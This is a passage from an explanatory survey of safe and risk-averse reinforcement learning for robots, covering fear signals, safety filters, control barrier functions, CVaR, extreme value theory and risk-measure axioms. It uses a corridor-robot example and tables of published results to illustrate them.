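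The number of combinations of features and actions is finite, so the algorithm eventually stops ruling them out. A-learning never rules out a way of behaving that always avoids harm signals. In the corridor, the short route is ruled out after the robot's first collision, which happens after 50 trips on average, and the robot takes the long route from then on.

This guarantee holds only if one option is completely safe. If the long route had even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the robot would eventually rule it out too. A single false bumper reading can also permanently rule out a harmless action. Ameloot suggests handling speed by sending a harm signal when a robot exceeds a time limit, but a 20-second limit in the corridor would rule out both the long route and standing still, leaving the robot with no available action once the short route had caused a collision.

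### A death that gives no feedback

Neither of these algorithms works if a catastrophe produces no signal. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene in which the agent has to reach a goal on the pavement. If the agent steps into the road, the episode ends without a penalty. It receives a reward only at the goal, and the reward is smaller if it takes longer to get there.

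To warn the agent, the researchers recorded 38 sequences of three steps towards the danger and 38 of three steps elsewhere. A network with a memory compares the agent's last three camera views with these recordings and outputs a probability that the agent is heading into danger. "Fear" in this system is the resemblance between the agent's behavior and the recorded approaches to danger. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent loses points.

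The table shows averages over five runs of 1,000 training episodes, each at most 150 steps long.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Fear with a low or middle threshold kept the agent alive somewhat longer, but the agent almost never reached the goal. Its average reward of 0.001 does not support Sanchez and colleagues' claim that it can solve environments of this kind. An earlier method that started from a ready-made optimal policy averaged 0.769. With the highest threshold, the agent survived less time than with no fear. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the learning algorithm, which explores too little to find the goal.

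The version based on single images made things worse. It subtracted a little reward at every step, wherever the agent was, so the agent lost less by dying early. The untrained robot in the corridor has the same incentive when it can end its time penalty by driving into the nearest wall. A fear signal that never fully falls to zero can therefore teach an agent to seek out the event the signal was meant to prevent.

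### Simulated threats and changing priorities

Designers can generate examples of danger instead of collecting them. In *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, He, Wu and colleagues (2024) modelled a driving system loosely on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in defensive reactions. The project's code page, TMIS-Turbo's *FNI-RL*, describes the mechanism as "adversarial imagination" within constrained reinforcement learning, which means that the system forecasts events that would go badly for the car and learns to drive under a limit on harm. Nanyang Technological University, where several of the researchers worked, explains in *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024) that "fear" combines anticipated bad events with uncertainty.

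The car trained in a traffic simulator on five tasks, including turns across oncoming traffic at junctions without signals. He and colleagues report that it outperformed other learning methods and drove about as well as 30 certified human drivers in safety-critical situations. NTU adds that it avoided collisions better than the human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut in. The results are strong for dangerous situations, but they don't establish how often the car would crash per kilometre of ordinary driving. The method also depends on its traffic model, because the car can't prepare for threats that the model never generates.

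Usai and Rizzo (2025) give the learner a smaller role in *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*. A *model predictive controller* directs the robot's motors. It uses a model of the robot's motion to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then plans again. A filter processes the sensor data, and a reinforcement learning agent uses the result to adjust the controller's priorities. Usai and Rizzo liken the filter to the thalamus, the learner to the amygdala, and the controller to the brainstem and cerebellum. "Fear" in this design is a shift in priorities in response to the surroundings, whereas the fear weight of Mahajan and colleagues rises when outcomes are surprising.

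Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025) reports a simulation with several kinds of moving hazard. The robot stayed about 3.1 metres away from dangerous objects, while two conventional robots came within 30 and 80 cm of them. Usai and Rizzo found that their design adapted better and needed less computation than standard predictive controllers and artificial potential fields, which steer a robot as though obstacles repelled it.

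A robot that always kept a distance of 3.1 metres could not use most corridors, and one that passes at 80 cm may still be safe, so collision rates and travel times would be a better basis for comparison than distance. Usai also acknowledges that the design suits quick, short-term reactions, and the team is working on a slower counterpart that would compare different scenarios before acting.

### A backup policy that takes over

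All the learners so far except A-learning can still choose a dangerous action if the reward is high enough. A *safety filter*, like the one that kept the cart on its track in the first section, overrides such an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a robot arm. The researchers first trained a *backup policy* only to dodge obstacles, starting from random positions and speeds. The arm then learned its actual task with the backup policy ready to take over.

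Every tenth of a second, the task policy proposes an action. A physics simulator runs that action, followed by a period of dodging by a backup policy, for example two seconds. If the simulated arm hits nothing, the real arm carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup policy's action from the escape route that the simulator found clear one step earlier. The arm never collides as long as the simulation is accurate and the simulator finds a new escape route before the old one ends.

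The researchers tested the filter on the worst possible learner by having the task policy act at random. In one environment, a space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed orbits. In another, balls flew at the arm from random directions. In the third, a simulated person reached for random points without regard for the arm. The table gives the average time until a collision.

| Environment | No filter | Dodging simulated for 0.1 s | Dodging simulated for 2 s |
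|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 2.6 s | 6.8 s | over 2,000 s |
| Thrown balls | 3.3 s | 10.4 s | 160 s |
| Reaching person | 3.4 s | 11.1 s | 72 s |

The filter replaced fewer than 8% of the actions in these tests. Simulating only 0.1 seconds ahead helped little, because the arm needs longer to get out of the way. The result with the person was weak because the hand moved randomly and the simulation was based on a guess about where it would go. When the researchers made the hand move exactly as simulated, the average time rose above 2,000 seconds. In the ball environment, simulating three seconds ahead instead of two shortened the average time to 116 seconds, because a single guess about the next ball becomes less useful further ahead.

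Braking is a poor substitute for dodging. With an emergency stop as the backup, the arm lasted between 14 and 32 seconds, because a ball can still hit a stationary arm. The corridor robot can stand still safely only because nothing in the example moves towards it.

The two-second simulation also took more than twice as long to compute as the motion itself. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained a *risk network* to estimate the probability that the backup policy would fail. It learned from simulated attempts that began with random states and actions, and it ran comfortably in real time. When the estimated risk exceeds a threshold set by the designer, the backup policy takes over. On a reaching task with thrown balls, a threshold that at first replaced 15% of actions let the arm reach 0.70 targets per second and avoid collisions for 69 seconds on average. With a threshold that at first replaced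 30%, the arm reached 0.52 targets per second and avoided collisions for 89 seconds on average. The researchers also ran the system on a real KUKA arm, but assumed that the obstacles moved as they had in training.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

A designer who can describe danger with a formula needs neither a simulation nor a risk network. A *control barrier function* h(q) assigns a number to each position q. The number is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A simple choice for h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The robot may move with velocity v only if

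∇h(q) · v ≥ −αh(q)

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a robot may approach a shelf at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and half a metre per second from half a metre away, and the limit falls to zero at the surface. A robot that obeys the condition continuously never crosses the boundary.

If the policy outputs a velocity that breaks the condition, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the shelf and the policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the shelf and 0.3 metres per second sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the shelf to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

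A filter like this normally stays in place for as long as the robot operates. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove it after training, partly because noisy estimates of a real robot's position make it unreliable. During training they corrected unsafe actions and also penalised the policy for proposing them, so that it would learn to propose safe actions itself. The penalty grows with the size of the violation and of the correction. In their navigation task, a proposal that broke the condition by 0.5 and needed a correction of 0.5 would lose 113 points, compared with only 1 point for a collision.

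The navigation task was a simulated robot moving among obstacles in two dimensions. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

| Training method | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without any protection. The filter had corrected its dangerous proposals throughout training, so training did not discourage them. Nearly all the caution that remained came from the penalty, since adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 points. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It also helped when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. In that test,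 success without the filter was 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran it on hardware without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera and adjusted its walking to avoid them, even when its commands would have taken it into them. On stairs it relied only on sensing its own body. The barrier function for this task measured the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high, but with a policy trained without the filter and penalty, it caught its feet and stumbled. It also managed several outdoor staircases.

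These tests show that trained caution can carry over to a real robot, but Yang and colleagues do not report a failure rate for the hardware. In the simulated navigation task, removing the filter from the combined method raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. When a failure would be catastrophic, that increase is a strong reason to keep the filter wherever the robot's sensors are good enough to support it.

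A filter also depends on accurate measurements and an accurate formula. If the robot overestimates the gap to a shelf by 10 cm, it can still be moving at 10 cm per second on contact (with α = 1). The basic formula also assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly, but a heavy robot needs time to brake. If somebody opens a door just in front of it, the permitted speed drops faster than the robot can slow down.

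### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | Needed in advance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear (Lipton and colleagues) | Past catastrophes and a way to recognise them | No warning of a new kind of danger |
| A-learning (Ameloot) | A reliable harm signal and at least one completely safe option | One false alarm removes a good action forever |
| Fear conditioning (Sanchez and colleagues) | Labelled examples of approaching danger | A badly chosen threshold makes the agent timid or reckless |
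| Simulated threats (He and colleagues) | A model of traffic | The car meets a threat that the model never produced |
| Adjusted priorities (Usai and Rizzo) | A model of the robot's motion and a trained module | Quick reactions miss dangers that take longer to develop |
| Backup policy (Kiemel and colleagues) | A simulator and a policy that can dodge | Obstacles move differently, or no escape exists |
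| Barrier function (Yang and colleagues) | A formula for safety and the positions of obstacles | An obstacle is missing from the formula or in the wrong place |

Several of these methods replace experience of real harm with knowledge supplied by the designer. This makes them attractive for physical robots, but a wrong assumption can go unnoticed until the robot collides with something. Learned predictors have a similar weakness in unfamiliar places, so other researchers have tested a classifier that blocks actions in gridworlds not used in its training.

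An imperfect predictor can be very useful. Suppose the corridor robot has one that raises an alarm before 90% of collisions and on 5% of harmless trips. At each alarm the robot turns back and takes the long route, losing 30 seconds, or 3 points. In 1,000 trips, the robot avoids 18 of the 20 collisions and interrupts 49 harmless trips. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false, yet the robot averages 8.80 points. It gives up about 11 points per prevented collision, compared with 100 if it always takes the long route.

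If somebody rearranges the building and the predictor then catches only half of the would-be collisions, collisions rise from two to ten per 1,000 trips. The robot's average return also rises slightly, to 8.82, because fewer alarms interrupt it, so a designer who watched only the return would conclude that the robot had improved.

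## Optimising the worst outcomes instead of the average

At a penalty of 50 points per collision, the corridor robot takes the short route because that route has the higher average return. The designer can have the robot maximise something other than its average return, instead of raising the penalty or limiting collisions.

A *risk measure* summarises a policy's possible returns as one number. The table compares the average with four risk-averse measures. G is the return, E is the average, and Var is the variance (the average squared distance from the average).

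| Measure | Formula | Short route | Long route | Long route wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[G] | 8 | 7 | never |
| Worst case | min G | −41 | 7 | always |
| Mean minus variance, k = 0.1 | E[G] − k Var[G] | 3.1 | 7 | k > 0.02 |
| Exponential utility, b = 0.1 | −(1/b) log E[exp(−bG)] | −4.7 | 7 | b > 0.026 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | average of G over the worst fraction α | −1 | 7 | α < 0.5 |

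The last measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the one that most of the work below uses. If α is at least 0.02, the worst fraction of short trips contains all the collisions, and uneventful trips make up the rest:

[0.02 × (−41) + (α − 0.02) × 9] / α = 9 − 1/α

The short route's CVaR is 8 at α = 1, where CVaR equals the average, and 7 at α = 0.5, where the two routes tie. For any α below 0.5, the robot takes the long route, even though the penalty is unchanged. Below α = 0.02, the short route's CVaR stays at −41.

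In this example, CVaR has the same effect as dividing the penalty by α, so at α = 0.1 the 50 points count as 500. CVaR therefore also makes a beginner freeze more easily. At α = 0.1, the beginner's collision rate has to fall below 3% instead of 30% before driving is better than standing still.

The worst case does not depend on how likely it is. If the long route had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, its worst return would be −43, two points lower than the short route's. A worst-case learner would then stand still, and if it had to drive, it would choose the short route. Majumdar and Pavone remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) that a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

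Exponential utility gives bad returns exponentially more weight. According to *Replay For Safety* (2021), it is close to the mean minus b/2 times the variance when b is small. That approximation would put the switch to the long route at b = 0.04, but the exact formula puts it at 0.026 because an exponential gives a rare loss of 50 points more weight than a square does.

### Remembering the worst result

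Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to the worst case. The rule works with costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better:

Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), c + γ min Q(s′, a′))

Here c is the cost of the step, and the minimum is over the next action a′. The estimate can rise but never fall, so after the corridor robot's first collision, the short route keeps its worst-case value no matter how many uneventful trips follow.

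The rule takes the worst case only over chance outcomes, whereas MaxPain also takes it over the robot's own choices. In the earlier ledge example, a robot that always goes where it steers would have a worst-case cost of zero at the edge, compared with 100 under MaxPain. If the robot could slip, however rarely, the cost would be 100 under both. *SQT* (2024) motivates the rule with a malicious adversary who might take control in the next state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) mentions that Heger also proposed a milder criterion, under which extremely rare outcomes don't affect the policy.

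Malfaz and Salichs, in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, keep the ordinary average and add a memory of the worst result. Their agent learns Q(s, a) in the usual way and also stores

Q_worst(s, a) ← min(Q_worst(s, a), r + γ max Q_worst(s′, a′))

It then chooses the action with the highest

Q_fear(s, a) = βQ(s, a) + (1 − β)Q_worst(s, a)

The *daring factor* β lies between 0 and 1. The worst result counts only if it is at or below a threshold the designer sets, so mildly bad results have no effect. "Fear" in this algorithm means the share of the score that comes from the worst result so far.

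Malfaz and Salichs tested this in a text-based game with an agent that had to manage its hunger, thirst and weakness. Food, water and medicine each relieved one need. An elixir relieved all three 95% of the time and otherwise poisoned the agent, for a loss of 12 points. After 45,000 steps of learning, the agent ran for six periods of 5,000 steps with different daring factors.

| Daring factor β | Times the agent drank the elixir | Poisonings |
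|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The bad memory also spread to earlier steps, so the cautious agent did not even walk towards the elixir. The agent learns Q and Q_worst separately from β, so a designer can change how cautious it is without retraining it. The evidence is thin because Malfaz and Salichs report a single trial and set the threshold at exactly the loss that the poison caused.

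The formula's result also depends very little on how often things go wrong. In the corridor, the short route scores 8β − 41(1 − β), which exceeds 7 only if β is above 0.98. If collisions were 100 times rarer, β would still need to exceed 0.96, although the risk would be negligible. At that lower collision rate, the short route would score 8.9 under CVaR with α = 0.1, and the robot would use it.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier took a middle course in 2002. They considered the worst case too restrictive for most purposes and saw no obvious way to learn exponential utility without a model of the world. Their algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, except that it multiplies positive temporal-difference errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. If each corridor trip counts as one step, the short route's estimate V settles where the two kinds of error balance:

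0.98(1 − κ)(9 − V) = 0.02(1 + κ)(V + 41)

At κ = 0 this gives 8, the average. The estimate drops below 7 once κ exceeds about 0.34, and it approaches −41 as κ approaches 1. Unlike the daring factor, κ is built into the learned values, so changing it requires retraining.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

A robot that knows only the average return of an action cannot work out its CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos set out in 2017, estimates the whole spread instead. A common version stores it as a list of quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that separates the lowest fraction τ of returns from the rest. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

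1. For each state and action, a network outputs a list of estimated quantiles in place of a single value.
2. After the robot acts, the algorithm takes the list for the next state and action, multiplies every entry by γ and adds the reward. The results serve as sample returns.
3. The algorithm adjusts each estimated quantile towards these samples.
4. To compare actions, the robot averages the lowest entries in each list, which gives an estimate of CVaR, and picks the action with the highest result.

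The third step relies on the *pinball loss*. For a quantile estimate θ at level τ and a sample y, it is

(y − θ)(τ − 1[y < θ])

where the bracket 1[y < θ] equals 1 if the sample lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. Reducing this loss moves θ up by an amount proportional to τ when the sample is higher, and down by an amount proportional to 1 − τ when it is lower. The movements cancel out when exactly a fraction τ of the samples lies below the estimate.

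With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the list for the corridor's short route should end up with two entries at −41 and 98 at 9. The average of the lowest ten is (2 × (−41) + 8 × 9) / 10 = −1, which is the correct CVaR. With only ten quantiles, the lowest is at the 5% level, where the return is already 9, so all ten entries equal 9 and the estimate doesn't reflect the collisions.

Rare events also make the low quantiles slow to learn. Suppose the estimate for the 1% level starts at 0 and the step size is 1 point. Each uneventful trip raises the estimate by 0.01 and each collision lowers it by 0.99, so it falls by 0.01 per trip on average. Reaching −41 takes about 4,100 trips and 82 collisions. A larger step size speeds up learning but makes the estimate fluctuate more.

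NS and colleagues describe the same problem with a standard formula. The variance of a quantile estimate from N samples is roughly

τ(1 − τ) / (N f²)

where f is the density of returns around that quantile. In a thin tail, f is small and the variance is large. If the density is ten times lower, the robot needs 100 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

Learned quantiles reflect only the randomness that appears in the robot's data, so after 20 trips without a collision, they could all equal 9. In *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control*, Yu and Rosendo (2021) argue that ignorance is a greater danger than randomness in engineering, because machines behave almost deterministically and most surprises come from missing information. Their robot learns a model of its own motion whose predictions vary more where data are scarce. It predicts many outcomes for each plan and computes CVaR over all of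 them, so an unfamiliar manoeuvre is rated as risky even if nothing bad has ever followed it. The method did well on a simulated walking robot, but it depends on the model's predictions varying enough in unfamiliar situations.

### Good trips that the learner never studies

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. The standard one for CVaR runs a batch of N episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and discards the rest. It then makes the actions in each remaining episode less likely, in proportion to how far the return G falls below the boundary q of that worst fraction:

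weight = (G − q) / (αN)

Suppose the corridor robot makes 100 trips, half on each route, and α is 0.1. On average, one of the 50 short trips includes a collision. The worst ten trips are then the collision trip and nine long trips that each return 7, so q is 7. The collision trip gets a negative weight and the other nine get zero. The algorithm correctly pushes the robot away from the short route, but it learns from only one trip in 100.

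Now suppose the robot stands still on 30 trips and takes the long route on 70. The worst ten trips all return −6, q is −6 and every weight is zero. The robot learns nothing, although 70 trips in the same batch show it what to do. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *blindness to success*. They prove that if a fraction β of episodes share the same lowest return, with β larger than α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

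n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For a million steps with 400 episodes each, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this is less than one in ten million.

The main test was the Guarded Maze, in which an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away an average of 32 points. A longer path around the zone has a lower average return but a better CVaR at α = 0.05. With the standard algorithm, the agent took the long path in as many as half the episodes of a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that path.

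Greenberg and colleagues changed training to start with α = 1, so the learner uses every episode, and to lower α to its target over the first 80% of training. They also added a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more frequent and weights the episodes to correct for this. In the corridor, the sampler could raise the collision rate from 2% to 20% and count each collision trip as a tenth of a trip. In 100 trips, the robot would then have 20 collisions to learn from instead of two.

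The agent learned the long path only with both changes. If α fell gradually but the guard appeared at the usual rate, the agent settled on the short path during the early, risk-neutral phase. With the sampler alone, it still did not learn the long path. In a simulated driving game with α = 0.01, the full method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the alternatives. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse in that game than a risk-neutral learner, even when performance was measured by CVaR.

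The sampler needs some control over training conditions. This is easy in a simulator, but on hardware it would mean deliberately exposing the robot to more danger.

### Capping the good returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but reduces any return above a cap K to K. The robot then maximises the average of the capped returns, E[min(G, K)]. With a cap of 7 in the corridor, the long route scores 7, the short route scores 0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 41 = 6.04, and standing still scores −6. The long route scores highest, and the robot can now learn from the 70 good trips in the batch that left the standard algorithm stuck.

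The method is exact if K equals the boundary of the worst fraction α of episodes under the best CVaR policy. For any policy, the worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the capped average, and the remaining episodes contribute at most (1 − α)K. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR.

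The designer doesn't know this boundary in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches. A cap of K = 9 is too high because the corridor robot becomes risk-neutral again, and K = −6 is too low because driving and standing still both score −6 unless there is a collision. To keep the cap from falling too low, Mead and colleagues set a minimum for it, usually slightly above the return of a policy that does nothing.

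They tested the method on a harder version of the Guarded Maze that had no limit on points lost for steps. All six training runs with capping found the best path. With a stronger version of the standard algorithm, two of six runs found it, one settled on the risky short path and three never reached the target. On a simpler grid version of the maze, both methods succeeded, but capping needed about half as many steps.

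The results depend on the minimum cap in a way the proof doesn't predict. In both mazes, the theoretically correct minimum worked badly because the agents found the short path first and stayed with it. A much lower minimum made path length irrelevant at first, so the agents could explore. But in a simulated moon landing, the usual low minimum did not work consistently, and the researchers had to train a risk-neutral policy first to find a suitable value.

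### Estimating disasters from near-disasters

Capping makes better use of ordinary trips, but it adds no information about extreme ones. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate the very worst. Beyond a high enough threshold, the tails of many distributions have approximately the same general form, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. Suppose a fraction p of losses exceeds the threshold u, by m on average. The average loss over the worst fraction α, for α smaller than p, is then approximately

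u + m[1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], with s = p/α

The number ξ describes how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0, the fraction inside the brackets becomes log s.

Suppose a robot has recorded its strongest contact force on each of 2,000 trips. On 100 of them, the force exceeded 20 newtons, by 10 newtons on average. The worst 0.1% consists of only two trips, but the formula uses all 100 trips above 20 newtons. It gives 20 + 10(1 + log 50), or about 69 newtons, at ξ = 0 and 89 newtons at ξ = 0.2. The estimate depends strongly on ξ, which is hard to determine from 100 trips. The method also needs losses that vary in size, so it would add nothing in the corridor, where every collision has a penalty of 50 points.

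NS and colleagues combined this idea with distributional learning by replacing the outermost 4% of the learned distribution with a fitted Pareto tail. They tested it on simulated walking and running machines, which risked a penalty whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far, and on a simulated robot that crossed hazard zones. The penalty occurred only 3% or 5% of the time. A failure means entering the risky condition, whether or not a penalty followed. The figures are averages over five trained agents.

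| Task | Failures, Pareto tail | Failures, best alternative | Reward, Pareto tail | Reward, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8% | 173 | 588 |
| One large hazard | 0% | 10.9% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9% | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The reduction in failures is large and consistent, but on Walker2d the agents lost most of the reward. The algorithm also fits the tail to the network's estimated quantiles, not directly to recorded losses, so the fitted tail has no data about kinds of accident that were missing from the network's training.

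*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) describes a related method that adjusts the policy directly. The method re-estimates the tail once for every parameter of the policy, so it is impractical for large neural networks. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by computing all the adjustments together. Their algorithm uses the ordinary CVaR estimate if a statistical test finds no threshold above which the Pareto form fits. They tested it on financial hedging rather than robots, and it behaved much like ordinary CVaR training in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones.

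### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose the corridor robot must first pass a door, where it has a 5% chance of a collision whatever it does. If it collides, it loses 50 points. Whether or not it collides, it then chooses between the short and the long route as before. The designer wants the best CVaR for the whole trip at α = 0.1.

If the robot always takes the long route after the door, its CVaR is −18. The CVaR rises to −17.5 if the robot takes the long route after passing the door safely but the short route after a collision. A trip with a collision at the door is already among the worst tenth, whatever happens next. CVaR depends only on the average within that tenth, and the short route has the higher average.

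If the robot recalculated CVaR for the rest of the trip when it reached the fork after such a collision, the short route would score −1 and the long route 7, so it would abandon its plan. A risk measure that avoids such reversals is called *time-consistent*, and CVaR of the total return is not. The plan is also bad for safety, because it makes the robot less careful just after a collision.

Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a robot judges a plan too risky at the start, even though it would accept the same plan one step later whatever happened in between. They recommend a *nested* measure, which applies CVaR or something similar at every step, starting from the last. This guarantees that the robot's judgements are consistent over time, but the result is hard to interpret and can be very pessimistic. For example, a robot might pass through two doors in a row, each with a 10% chance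 of a collision. It would collide at both doors on only 1% of trips, but the nested CVaR at α = 0.1 is −100, as if both collisions were certain. The CVaR of the total loss is −55.

Where the nested version is acceptable for a robot, *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) develops a form of Q-learning and demonstrates it on an assignment problem and a short gambling problem. Exponential utility avoids the conflict when rewards are undiscounted, because an earlier loss multiplies exp(−bG) by the same factor for every option and so cannot change how the options rank. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for exponential utility.

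A designer who wants the CVaR of the whole trip has to let the robot keep track of its points so far. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, start from a standard identity for the CVaR of a policy, in which the maximum is over a threshold K:

CVaR = max over K of {K − (1/α) E[max(K − G, 0)]}

For the short route at α = 0.1, the best K is 9, and the formula gives 9 − 10 × 0.02 × 50 = −1. The term max(K − G, 0) is the shortfall, the number of points by which the return G falls below the threshold K. In an earlier formulation by Bäuerle and Ott, the robot gets feedback about the shortfall only at the end of the episode. Muni and colleagues instead reward the robot at each step for reducing the shortfall and penalise it for increasing the shortfall.

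Without discounting, these rewards are the same as the step-by-step rewards that Mead and colleagues use for capped returns. The main difference is that Muni and colleagues learn values for thousands of thresholds in one run. They can then look up the best threshold and its policy for any α. They also prove that their learning rule converges.

They tested the method on a small grid where a robot lost 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moved in an unintended direction. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and eventually switched to a longer, safer route. At low α it had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral robot. The method stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and threshold, so it would need neural networks to work with camera images.

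Muni and colleagues also report a criticism of the distributional method described above. A robot that picks the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the trip optimises neither the CVaR of the whole trip nor the nested CVaR. After the collision at the door, for example, it would take the long route, which departs from the best overall plan. Many designers would prefer that choice, but they could not state exactly what the robot is optimising.

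### Six requirements for a risk measure

With so many measures available, Majumdar and Pavone ask which ones a robot can sensibly use. They imagine a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might cause. The size of the deposit is the risk, and they propose six axioms for it:

- **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another in every situation, its deposit is at least as large.
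- **Translation invariance:** a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- **Positive homogeneity:** if all costs double, so does the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- **Comonotone additivity:** if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum.
- **Law invariance:** two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

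The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, as does any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. No other measure does. For example, giving equal weight to the average and to CVaR at α = 0.1 would score the short route at (8 − 1) / 2 = 3.5.

Mean minus variance satisfies only the last axiom. Because it violates monotonicity, a robot maximising it can waste points on purpose. Suppose the corridor has only the short route and k is 1. A robot that drives normally scores 8 − 49 = −41. If it idles for 50 seconds after every safe passage of the dangerous corner, its uneventful trips return 4 instead of 9. The average falls to 3.1, but the variance falls to 39.7, so the score rises to −36.6.

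*Value at risk*, the boundary of the worst fraction α, is not subadditive. If two robots each have a 2% chance of a collision that loses 50 points, and α is 0.03, the deposit for either robot alone is zero because its collisions are rarer than 3%. The chance that at least one of them collides is almost 4%, so the deposit for the pair is 50. Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are. At α = 0.1, the short route's value at risk is 9 whether a collision loses 50 points or 50 million. Limits on the probability of a collision don't account for severity either, although Majumdar and Pavone consider them suitable when all that matters is whether a collision occurs.

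Exponential utility, the measure that avoids the time-consistency problem, violates three of the axioms, including positive homogeneity. When all costs double, its deposit more than doubles. Whether this is a reason to reject it is debatable, because twice the damage can be more than twice as bad if the robot can no longer be repaired. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether the two axioms about combining costs make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do the two separately, so comparing one deposit for both tasks with a separate deposit for each means little.

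The axioms rule out some irrational behaviour, but they don't require caution, because the plain average satisfies all six. They also don't specify α. Majumdar and Pavone suggest inferring a suitable measure from how people judge risk in the same task. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) let a robot moving through crowds learn its own risk level as conditions change.

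## Robots with an adjustable level of caution

A robot trained at a single risk level is equally cautious everywhere. *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), from the South Korean research company Naver Labs, describes an attempt to make one robot move very carefully near small children and very efficiently in warehouse zones reserved for robots. Because training can take hours, the company also wanted to change the risk level without retraining the robot.

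### One policy for many levels

The usual solution is to make the risk level an input to the policy, alongside the sensor readings. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random risk level and scores the robot's actions according to it. The network learns which behaviour suits each level.

With a penalty of 50 points per collision, the corridor robot switches to the long route once α falls below 0.5. Lowering α from 1 to 0.6 therefore has no effect, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 prevents every collision, so an operator can't assume that risk falls in proportion to α.

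Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, mainly used a measure named after Wang, who proposed it for pricing insurance. It replaces the probability τ of getting a given return or less with

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A positive β makes bad outcomes count as more likely, and a negative β makes the robot risk-seeking.

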